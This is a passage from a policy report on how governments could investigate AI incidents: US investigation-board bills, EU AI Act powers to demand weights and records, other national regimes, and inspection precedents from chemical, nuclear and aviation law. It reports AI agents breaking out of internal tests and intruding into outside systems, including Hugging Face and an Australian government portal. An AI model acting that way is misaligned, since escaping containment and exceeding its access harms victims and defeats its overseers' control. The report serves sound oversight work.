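Supporters have praised the bill's audit provisions. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but said its text could still improve. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors besides Obernolte and Trahan. The House referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and it was still there in September.

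The FRONTIER Act would make developers keep their assessments for five years, but it has no comparable rule for the logs and transcripts of an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill also from July, would require developers to preserve forensic records after an incident, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports. It would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and set penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to a POLITICO report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors.

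### Two proposals for an investigation board

On 24 September Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill much closer to the NTSB model. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with five members serving five-year terms. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them, and at most three could belong to the same party. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the board's staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. The board would not assign legal fault or liability.

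The board could subpoena testimony and other evidence. It would also examine near misses and failures of government oversight, and would have to publish its findings. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, organisations and individuals could report near misses voluntarily and anonymously.

Markey argues that the public is learning about AI break-ins piecemeal because companies have little incentive to disclose their failures. An Australian case supports him. In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by the government agency Services Australia, and the company learned of the breach in August. Johnson reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI notified the government only on 10 September, by writing to a general inbox. A board with subpoena power could find out who at the company knew about the breach during those weeks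 and why they did not call anyone in the government.

Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the second proposal, the ROOT CAUSE Act, in the House on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, selecting them by published criteria. It could open a case only after a majority vote, and its findings would not make anyone liable.

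Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill would also set rules on conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material. The access rules matter most. If they let the board compel a developer to produce records, it could do much of what Markey's board could. If the board has to rely on developers' cooperation, it would resemble the Cyber Safety Review Board, except that it would have its own statute.

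| Bill | Who would investigate | What starts a case | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed assessor retained by the developer | An order from the Under Secretary after an incident | Assessor's access to records, staff and systems at the largest developers |
| Markey's bill | Independent five-member board | A major cyber incident or near miss | Subpoenas for testimony and other evidence |
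| ROOT CAUSE Act | Board inside CISA | A majority vote of the board | Rules on access to information set by the bill |

#### Where to put the board

A board inside CISA could use the agency's secure computers and staff with security clearances instead of spending its first years acquiring its own. CISA also already works with companies that suffer cyberattacks. The proposal has sponsors from both parties, which gives it a better chance of surviving a change of majority in Congress.

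The disadvantage is that the board might have to criticise its host. If CISA had received a warning about an AI break-in and failed to pass it on, the investigators would be examining colleagues in the department that controls their budget. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of conflict. Markey's board would be better placed to investigate the government, although it would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also tests frontier models.

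Neither design fully protects board members from removal. The president removed an NTSB member, Alvin Brown, in 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the legal limits on removing agency officials. Congress can make an agency hard to abolish, but a five-year term may no longer guarantee that a member serves for five years. Rules that require the board to open certain cases and publish its findings would therefore be useful, because new members could not quietly drop an investigation.

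#### What the boards would miss

Both boards would focus on cyber incidents. Markey's would concentrate on federal systems and systems that support critical infrastructure, and it is unclear whether a company hosting AI models belongs in the second group. An incident without a break-in, such as a chatbot encouraging users' delusions or a model helping someone design a weapon, would probably fall outside both boards' work. A broader mandate would let the same investigators examine these cases, but they would need more varied skills and much clearer rules for choosing cases.

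A cyber board might also lack the powers needed to study a model. Subpoenas would have produced the 1,196 transcripts that METR eventually received from OpenAI, probably without three rounds of negotiation, but they would not necessarily have let anyone run the locked prototype. Congress could let investigators specify experiments that the developer must run on its own machines while the investigators watch. If Congress also required developers to preserve records immediately and provided for a court hearing within days, investigators would have most of the powers the NTSB has, without moving any model weights.

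Some developers might become less open with a board that could subpoena them. A company that expects a subpoena will involve its lawyers early, and staff may answer only the questions put to them. The NTSB's experience suggests that this risk is manageable, since manufacturers routinely help the agency even though it could compel them. They have their own reasons to cooperate, such as the early warning of faults that parties to an investigation receive.

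### The case for using existing law first

Opponents of new legislation argued at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December that the government has not used the powers it already has (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate before considering new ones. He pointed to laws against fraud and theft and to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

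The hacking law is hard to apply to these incidents because a person is criminally liable only if they intend to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the 2026 cases no human asked the agents to break in. Senator Josh Hawley, another Missouri Republican, has suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. That would give prosecutors a reason to investigate, but engineers who feared prosecution would be less willing to explain their mistakes to anyone.

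Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours light regulation of new technology, made a stronger argument at the hearing, tracing the break-ins to human decisions. People designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He argued that the law can require them to take reasonable care and hold them responsible if they do not. He also wanted more aggressive action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices.

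The FTC can already compel companies to produce documents, answer written questions and testify. If a developer told customers that its testing was safely isolated when it was not, the commission could investigate immediately. But it would have to connect the incident to an unfair or deceptive practice, which may be difficult when the agents escaped from an internal test. Hugging Face could also seek evidence from OpenAI through a private lawsuit, but the case could take years, and a settlement might keep the evidence private.

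Chilson's view of the cause is also a good argument for giving investigators broad access. To decide whether people at OpenAI took reasonable care, someone has to know who lowered the safeguards, who saw the June alert and what they understood at the time. METR's agreement largely left these questions out. Existing law may be enough to punish carelessness once someone has proved it, but it provides no reliable way to find out what happened when there is no suspected violation to give an agency jurisdiction.

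Burlison also warned that a regulation might take two or three years to develop, and that the technology could look entirely different by then. That is a good reason to keep detailed technical standards out of law. It applies less to investigative powers, because a right to see records and question witnesses does not depend on how a model works. The NTSB could demand Tesla's Autopilot data under powers that Congress wrote long before such systems existed.

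Democrats at the hearing promised investigations of AI companies and new rules from January. Congressional committees already have subpoena power, so they could obtain documents and testimony even if none of these bills pass. Committees are less suited to reading thousands of transcripts or designing experiments, and their hearings tend to follow political priorities.

Other proposals are still being developed. In November, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy set out the SAFE AI Act, which would require developers to publish and enforce safety frameworks and create channels for working with the government and outside researchers. None of the bills described here had become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

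## Legal powers over developers in the European Union and other countries

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order an AI developer to let outside experts run and inspect its model, including the weights, and to fine the developer if it refuses. No American body clearly has this power. The power comes from the EU's AI Act and covers *general-purpose AI models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission exercises it through its AI Office.

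### From an alert to a fine

The table sets out the steps in *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

| Step | What the developer must provide | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Nothing yet | No penalty |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Documents the Act already requires, and any other information needed to assess compliance | A fine, which can also follow an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |
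| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | A fine |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Repairs, new safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | A fine |
| Decision on a fine (Article 101) | Its reply to the preliminary findings, if it wants to give one | The Commission can decide without a reply |

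The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. It can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the criteria for *systemic risk*, the category with the heaviest duties. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), part of the Commission's rules for the panel, requires a majority of the members, or 31 of the 60, to support an alert. The Commission can then decide whether to use its other powers. It can request information even without an alert.

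A request for information must state its purpose and set a deadline. The standard documents describe the model and how the developer tested it. They mostly exclude transcripts and change logs, so the Commission would have to request these as additional information. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for incomplete answers. The first set of transcripts METR received from OpenAI contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. If the Commission had asked for everything relevant and received the same set, it could have fined OpenAI for negligence.

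If the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also go straight to an evaluation when it is investigating a systemic risk. Article 92 mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means", but the Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), specify that the Commission can ask for access to the weights and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have.

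Several of these rules address problems that METR had at OpenAI. The Commission can set a minimum processing speed, whereas OpenAI decided how fast METR's AI agents could read transcripts. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The developer can object to an outside expert but has no veto.

The Commission may keep a standing list of experts and appoint people from it without a new selection procedure. Such a list resembles the UN's roster of chemical weapons experts more than the NTSB's go team, but it would save time after an incident. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. METR's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore count against it, although such ties do not automatically exclude an expert.

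Lawyers disagree about how much the Commission can do with what it finds. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Article 93 lets the Commission request a restriction or recall, but the developer has to carry it out, and the penalty for refusing is a fine. The procedural rules go further. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act, the Commission can order the developer to keep a model off the market, even if proceedings have not yet been opened.

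The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €30 billion in turnover could pay up to €900 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. A developer determined to hide something could spend those weeks contesting the demand while the evidence stayed on its computers.

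### Whether inspectors can enter a developer's offices

For general-purpose models, neither the Act nor the procedural rules give the Commission an express right to enter premises. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, created such a right for *AI systems*, the products that companies build around models. Under *Article 75a*, the AI Office can inspect the offices of companies whose systems it supervises. According to the Omnibus, these are mainly systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems that belong to very large online platforms. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex are in the first group.

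| Power | Over general-purpose models | Over AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the technology | Yes, including weights | Yes, with explanations from the company |
| Enter business premises | No express power | Yes, within the EU |
| Question staff | No express power | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order a company to keep data | No express power | Yes |
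| Impose daily penalties | No rate set | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

Agence Europe compared a draft of the inspection powers to the competition-law powers the Commission has long used to search companies suspected of fixing prices. Inspectors can copy records and seal rooms, and national police can help if a company obstructs them. In countries that require a judge's permission first, the judge may check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not ask whether the investigation is necessary or demand to see the AI Office's file.

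The daily penalties also give the AI Office a better way to deal with delay. For a company with €30 billion in annual turnover, they could reach about €4.1 million a day. After 219 days at that rate, the total would equal the largest possible fine under Article 101, and it would keep growing until the company cooperated.

Inspectors' powers after an incident could depend on whether it involves a model or a system. If a customer's copy of Codex broke into a hospital, inspectors could enter OpenAI's European offices and order the company to keep the logs. If a research model did the same during an internal test, they would probably have neither power. This is a serious weakness because the summer's intrusions all began in tests. Fortune reported in July that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff, but Article 75a expressly grants that right only for inspections concerning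 systems.

#### What national authorities can do

National authorities supervise most *high-risk systems*, such as those companies use to screen job applicants. Articles 73 and 74 of the Act give these authorities powers that would be useful to an accident investigator. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authority and investigate the cause itself. It must also inform the authority before altering the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. OpenAI was under no such rule when its responders wiped compromised machines on 19 July.

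The authority can also see the system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. It can obtain source code if it needs the code to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. General EU product law also lets it carry out unannounced inspections. These powers will have little effect for some time, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

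### The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Indian Express reported that, according to officials speaking on 31 July, both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Fortune reported that the office was adding 38 more. The example team of 17 investigators would have taken up almost half of the 36-person unit, which also has to cover every other frontier model.

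The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. A separate set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. These were general questions about compliance, not yet an attempt to reconstruct the summer's incidents.

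Another case emerged in September. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board. The Commission said OpenAI had sent the EU an incident report, and a spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* said such reports are "not just a tick-box". The spokesperson did not say exactly when OpenAI had sent its report.

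On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel. According to Punto Informatico, she told its members about loss-of-control incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that she had confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests.

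Virkkunen later said that the companies had answered the general questions, and that on 6 November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she explained that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents happened in Europe.

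Virkkunen dated the questions about the incidents to November, but Bloomberg's sources dated them to October. If Virkkunen's date is right, the questions came almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face ended, long after 30-day logs would have expired. OpenAI did preserve its evidence, but the Commission had no express power over models that would have let it require OpenAI to do so.

The formal proceedings that the Commission was planning by early December could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would start the formal process for imposing a fine, but the Commission's procedural rules let it gather evidence before then by requesting information and evaluating a model. It could therefore have ordered access to GPT-5.6 Sol in the autumn, though it has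 not announced any such order.

Even after a successful case, Hugging Face and the public might not learn why the agents behaved as they did. The Commission has to protect business secrets, and its rules for these proceedings do not require it to explain the causes publicly. Once the Commission issues preliminary findings, the company under investigation can ask to see the file. Outside lawyers and experts hired by the company can see more of it, under confidentiality terms. The rules give victims no similar right.

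The risk of a political backlash may also make the Commission cautious. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned of "a very big price". A demand for an American developer's model weights could provoke a stronger reaction than a questionnaire would.

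### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as models made and used solely for scientific research. Its preamble adds that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for "research, development and prototyping activities" before release (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu, 2024). OpenAI's research prototype, which powered about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, appears to match that description.

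The Commission told MLex in September that a developer's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. In October a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, according to Punto Informatico.

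Some lawyers object that the Act covers only models already on the market. This is a strong objection to the official's argument. Under the Act, a model is on the market when someone supplies it in the course of business for distribution or use. If OpenAI's agents break into another company's servers, they may cause damage, but OpenAI has not supplied that company with a model.

The Commission's argument about internal use has more support. The preamble says that a developer's duties should not apply when it uses its own model for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that testing a prototype helps OpenAI build its next product, or that the theft of private data affected people's rights. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the preamble can guide a court's reading of the Act but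 cannot create a duty by itself.

Another possible argument for applying the Act is that its research exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act should not create a "regulatory black hole" when an agent leaves a controlled environment. But the Act's definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial that gathers data outside a laboratory. It does not obviously cover an accident in which a developer wrongly believed its laboratory was sealed.

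The Commission may be able to avoid much of this dispute by focusing on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using in July. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. Sol powered only about 5% of the 700 agents that joined the attack, but both models ran in the same tests. The Commission could argue that it needs the transcripts of those tests to judge how OpenAI managed Sol.

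Investigators would find it harder to run experiments on the locked prototype. If the prototype does not legally count as a general-purpose model, Article 92 gives no right of access to it. A court ruling on the research exemption could therefore determine whether European investigators can rerun most of the agents involved.

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them began only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before that date. Weak monitoring that continued after 2 August, or a misleading answer to the autumn's questions, would be easier to penalise.

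Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case does not provide legal certainty. He said the law would need an update if the exemption proved broad. A narrow amendment could keep ordinary research exempt but apply the powers to request information, preserve evidence and examine a model whenever a test affected someone outside the developer. Developers would then know in advance what evidence they had to keep, without needing permission for each experiment.

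### When the evidence is in the United States

The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU who keeps its technical documents available to the AI Office. But the representative does not have to hold transcripts or weights, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's main research offices are in California.

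European officials' right to enter premises when investigating AI systems applies only within the EU, and they cannot search an office in San Francisco without American consent. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, where inspectors could question local staff and copy records, but employees there may not have permission to open research transcripts.

Remote access solves part of this problem. Evaluators in Brussels could run experiments on a model in an American data centre if the developer connected them, and the procedural rules allow the Commission to demand that connection. They would find it much harder to check whether the developer had supplied the right checkpoint or a complete set of logs. Evaluators could compare hashes if the developer had recorded and shared them soon after the incident, but the AI Act doesn't require this.

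If a developer refused, the Commission could fine it and try to restrict its sales in Europe. American courts generally don't enforce another government's penalties, so the Commission would depend on the money and business it could reach itself. It would therefore have considerable leverage over a company with many European customers, but little over a research laboratory that sells nothing in the EU.

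A US law, 28 U.S.C. 1782, lets a federal court order someone in the United States to give testimony or documents for use in a foreign proceeding. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the law could apply to a competition case before the European Commission, although the Commission itself opposed AMD's request. Judges may still refuse requests that the law allows. A US court might grant a narrow request for transcripts but would probably hesitate to order a company to expose its model weights.

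Voluntary access can be uneven, as the EU found when it tried to examine new models. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, although the UK's institute had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that the Commission had promised to secure access "if needed" once its powers began.

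ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had begun testing Anthropic's model by September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency waited five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, compared with about a week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The start of enforcement may have encouraged Anthropic to provide access, but the company had already agreed to do so in principle in June. A five-month wait is inconvenient when testing a model before release, but it could ruin an incident investigation.

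China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official permission. A Chinese developer that received one of the Commission's binding requests might therefore have to break either Chinese or EU law.

### Powers in Britain, South Korea, Japan and China

The United Kingdom has no general AI law like the EU's. Its AI Security Institute relies on voluntary access to models and has no power to demand a developer's records. The institute has found unauthorised actions in its own tests (19 in 10 of 122 runs, according to a report carried by Euronext), but it already had the records of those tests.

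British regulators with legal powers cover narrower subjects. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the data protection regulator can demand information, inspect premises and seek a search warrant, and destroying evidence to frustrate such a demand is a crime. Reuters' *UK regulator says it is monitoring developments after rogue AI agent hacks* shows that the regulator was following the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in August. The regulator would need to find a connection to personal data before using those powers.

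Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can make a company run a test of its systems and let officials watch remotely. This power would be valuable in AI investigations. The law covers services such as social networks and search engines, so Ofcom could use the power in the inquiry into Grok on X that it opened in January 2026, but probably not to investigate a failed hacking test inside a laboratory.

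South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the science ministry broader authority. The ministry can demand material when it suspects a breach of certain duties, send officials into a company's offices to examine records, and order the company to stop or correct the breach. Developers of the largest models must have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

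The sanctions are much weaker than the inspection powers. The maximum fine for ignoring a corrective order is 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial amount for a frontier developer, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry's power to enter an office may still be useful against companies with Korean staff, but it would not extend to servers abroad.

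Japan relies almost entirely on companies' cooperation. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires the government to study cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights, and to give companies guidance based on the results. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing and gives officials no right of entry. An investigator could still use older laws, such as those on personal data or computer crime, if they covered the incident.

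China's authorities have wide powers over AI services offered to the public. The country's 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to cooperate with inspections, provide technical help, and explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Police can inspect internet companies on site or remotely. The authorities can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the generative AI rules.

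The same 2023 rules exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Chinese regulators could therefore face a problem similar to the EU's with models that are still being tested, although police and cybersecurity laws would give them other ways to get access. The regulators are also much less independent of the government than a safety board would need to be. A developer might have to open its records to them, but people outside the state could not be confident of seeing the findings.

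### The French search of X's offices

French prosecutors have gone further than any of the regulators above to force access to evidence. They opened a criminal inquiry into X in January 2025, at first over complaints that the company had manipulated its recommendation algorithm. That July, X said it had refused their request for access to the algorithm and to live data on users' posts. Prosecutors later extended the inquiry to X's chatbot Grok, which had produced Holocaust denial and sexualised fake images of real people.

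On 3 February 2026, the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit searched X's offices in the city with help from French gendarmes and Europol, the EU's police agency. Prosecutors also summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. The suspected offences included denial of crimes against humanity and complicity in possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political.

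The Commission took a slower approach to the same chatbot. In January it ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It then opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The preservation order required no raid and, if X obeyed it, also protected records outside Paris. A similar power over OpenAI would have been useful in July.

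A search is most useful when investigators have reason to think a company will hide or destroy evidence. It works poorly for a safety investigation, because staff who fear charges are less willing to talk. Police who seize a laptop in Paris may find emails about who approved a change to Grok, but they are unlikely to find the model's weights or full training records. French law lets them collect data on servers abroad that the seized computer can access, but only within the limits of international agreements.

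## Inspecting states and systems that states control

French police could search X's offices because companies in France have to obey French law. No court or police force has that kind of authority over a state. The closest thing is the UN Security Council, which imposed weapons inspections on Iraq after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. But any of the council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most frontier developers.

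Inspectors need a state's consent. A state can give it in advance by joining a treaty, or negotiate terms after an incident.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors an unusually strong right of entry. Its article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets any member request a *challenge inspection* of any location in another member's territory, including a military base, and requires the accused state to permit it. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, so the accused state would need 31 other governments to agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

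The timetable below comes from *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Its time limits are shorter for sites that the host has already declared.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 hours after arrival in the country | The host must have started recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
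| 24 hours | The host must have accepted the inspectors' boundary for the site or proposed a different one that includes all of it |
| 36 hours | The host must have brought the inspectors to the edge of the site |
| 108 hours | The inspectors must have access inside |
| 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

No inspector can be a citizen of the accusing or the accused state. The accuser may send an observer, and if the host turns the observer away, the final report must record it. The report must also assess how much access and cooperation the host gave, and it goes to every member state. The host can ask for unrelated secrets to stay out of the report, but the inspectors' organisation decides. OpenAI had much more control over METR's report than the host has over this one.

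The host can protect its secrets during the inspection through *managed access*. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

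The treaty gives the host no right to refuse an inspection, but the American statute that implements it lets the president deny one that may threaten national security. A private owner can also refuse consent. According to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that handles these inspections, an owner has four hours to answer a request, and if the owner refuses, the bureau helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant.

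No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accusing state has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its spies, and if inspectors arrive too late to find anything, a guilty state could look innocent. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have used the procedure in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. The possibility of a challenge may deter some cheating, but nobody knows how well the timetable would work against a government determined to obstruct the inspection.

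### Nuclear inspections and North Korea's refusal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It regularly inspects the facilities that states declare. States that have accepted an Additional Protocol grant it *complementary access*, which inspectors use to look for undeclared material or to resolve questions about a declaration.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the IAEA must give a government at least 24 hours' notice before visiting an undeclared location and at least two hours' notice before certain inspections of declared facilities. In exceptional circumstances, it can give less than two hours' notice for those inspections. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* adds that inspectors can collect environmental samples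 beyond declared locations and visit factories that make sensitive nuclear equipment.

The most powerful states accept weaker inspection terms than other states. The United States, one of five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, opened only civilian facilities under its protocol. NTI (2021), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that the United States excluded activities with direct national security significance and kept the right to decide when managed access applies. If an AI treaty followed this precedent, the countries with the most capable models would face the least inspection.

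The IAEA can request a *special inspection* when routine inspections and declarations cannot settle a case. Special inspections have no fixed notice period. The agency normally needs the state's agreement to visit additional locations, but its governing board can declare access essential and urgent.

A state can refuse inspection, as North Korea did in 1993. The year before, it had declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but samples that inspectors wiped from its equipment suggested several operations over a longer period. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste, and showed its board American satellite images of them. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

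The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, and a 1994 deal with the United States postponed the question of the two sites. Inspectors never entered the sites, but they had still caught North Korea in a false declaration, because the chemistry of its own samples contradicted what it had declared. An AI investigator who doubts a government's transcripts has no comparable physical evidence to test.

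### Who leads after an air crash

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation covers investigations that involve several states. The state where a crash happens leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the states where the airline is based and where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and each of them can send an *accredited representative* with advisers. Representatives can visit the scene, examine wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, and obtain copies of relevant documents. A state that lost citizens can send an expert with narrower rights.

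The sole purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent future accidents. Gomez and colleagues note that Annex 13 also requires investigations of near misses. The lead state should send a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish within a year. Before publishing, it sends a draft to the other states, which normally have 60 days to comment.

A state can hand the lead of an investigation to another country. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. A participating state can also publish its disagreements. When Ethiopia's final report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX did not include all the comments of the American investigators, the NTSB published them itself.

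Annex 13 works badly when the state leading the investigation caused the crash. In January 2020 Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board, and Iran was entitled to lead the inquiry. It denied responsibility for three days and did not send the flight recorders to France to be read until July. Other countries had rights to take part but no way to make Iran hurry. If a government's AI system caused an international incident, that government's investigators would have the same conflict of interest.

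### Syria and Wuhan

Without a treaty that gives them entry, investigators need an invitation from the host state, which can set the terms already knowing what they might find. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it asked the UN in March 2013 to investigate an attack at Khan al-Asal, which it blamed on rebels. The UN also wanted to examine allegations against the government. Syria and the UN argued for months, and the inspectors reached Damascus only on 18 August, with permission to visit three sites.

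Three days later, rockets hit Ghouta, a few miles from their hotel. Syria did not agree to a visit until 25 August. The inspectors also needed the cooperation of the rebels who held the area, and a sniper fired on their convoy on the way in. They had only a few hours on each of three days, but they collected soil, blood and rocket fragments themselves and sent samples to laboratories in Europe.

The UN reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin. The inspectors' mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets, but they published the rockets' direction of flight, which others used to estimate the launch point. The inspectors also warned that people had been moving munitions at one site.

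China gave the study of the origins of COVID-19 much more time but less independent access to evidence. The World Health Organization (WHO) and China agreed in 2020 that Chinese scientists would do most of the work and international experts would review it with them. The experts spent 28 days in Wuhan from January 2021, including 14 days in quarantine. They visited hospitals, the Huanan food market and, for a few hours, the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

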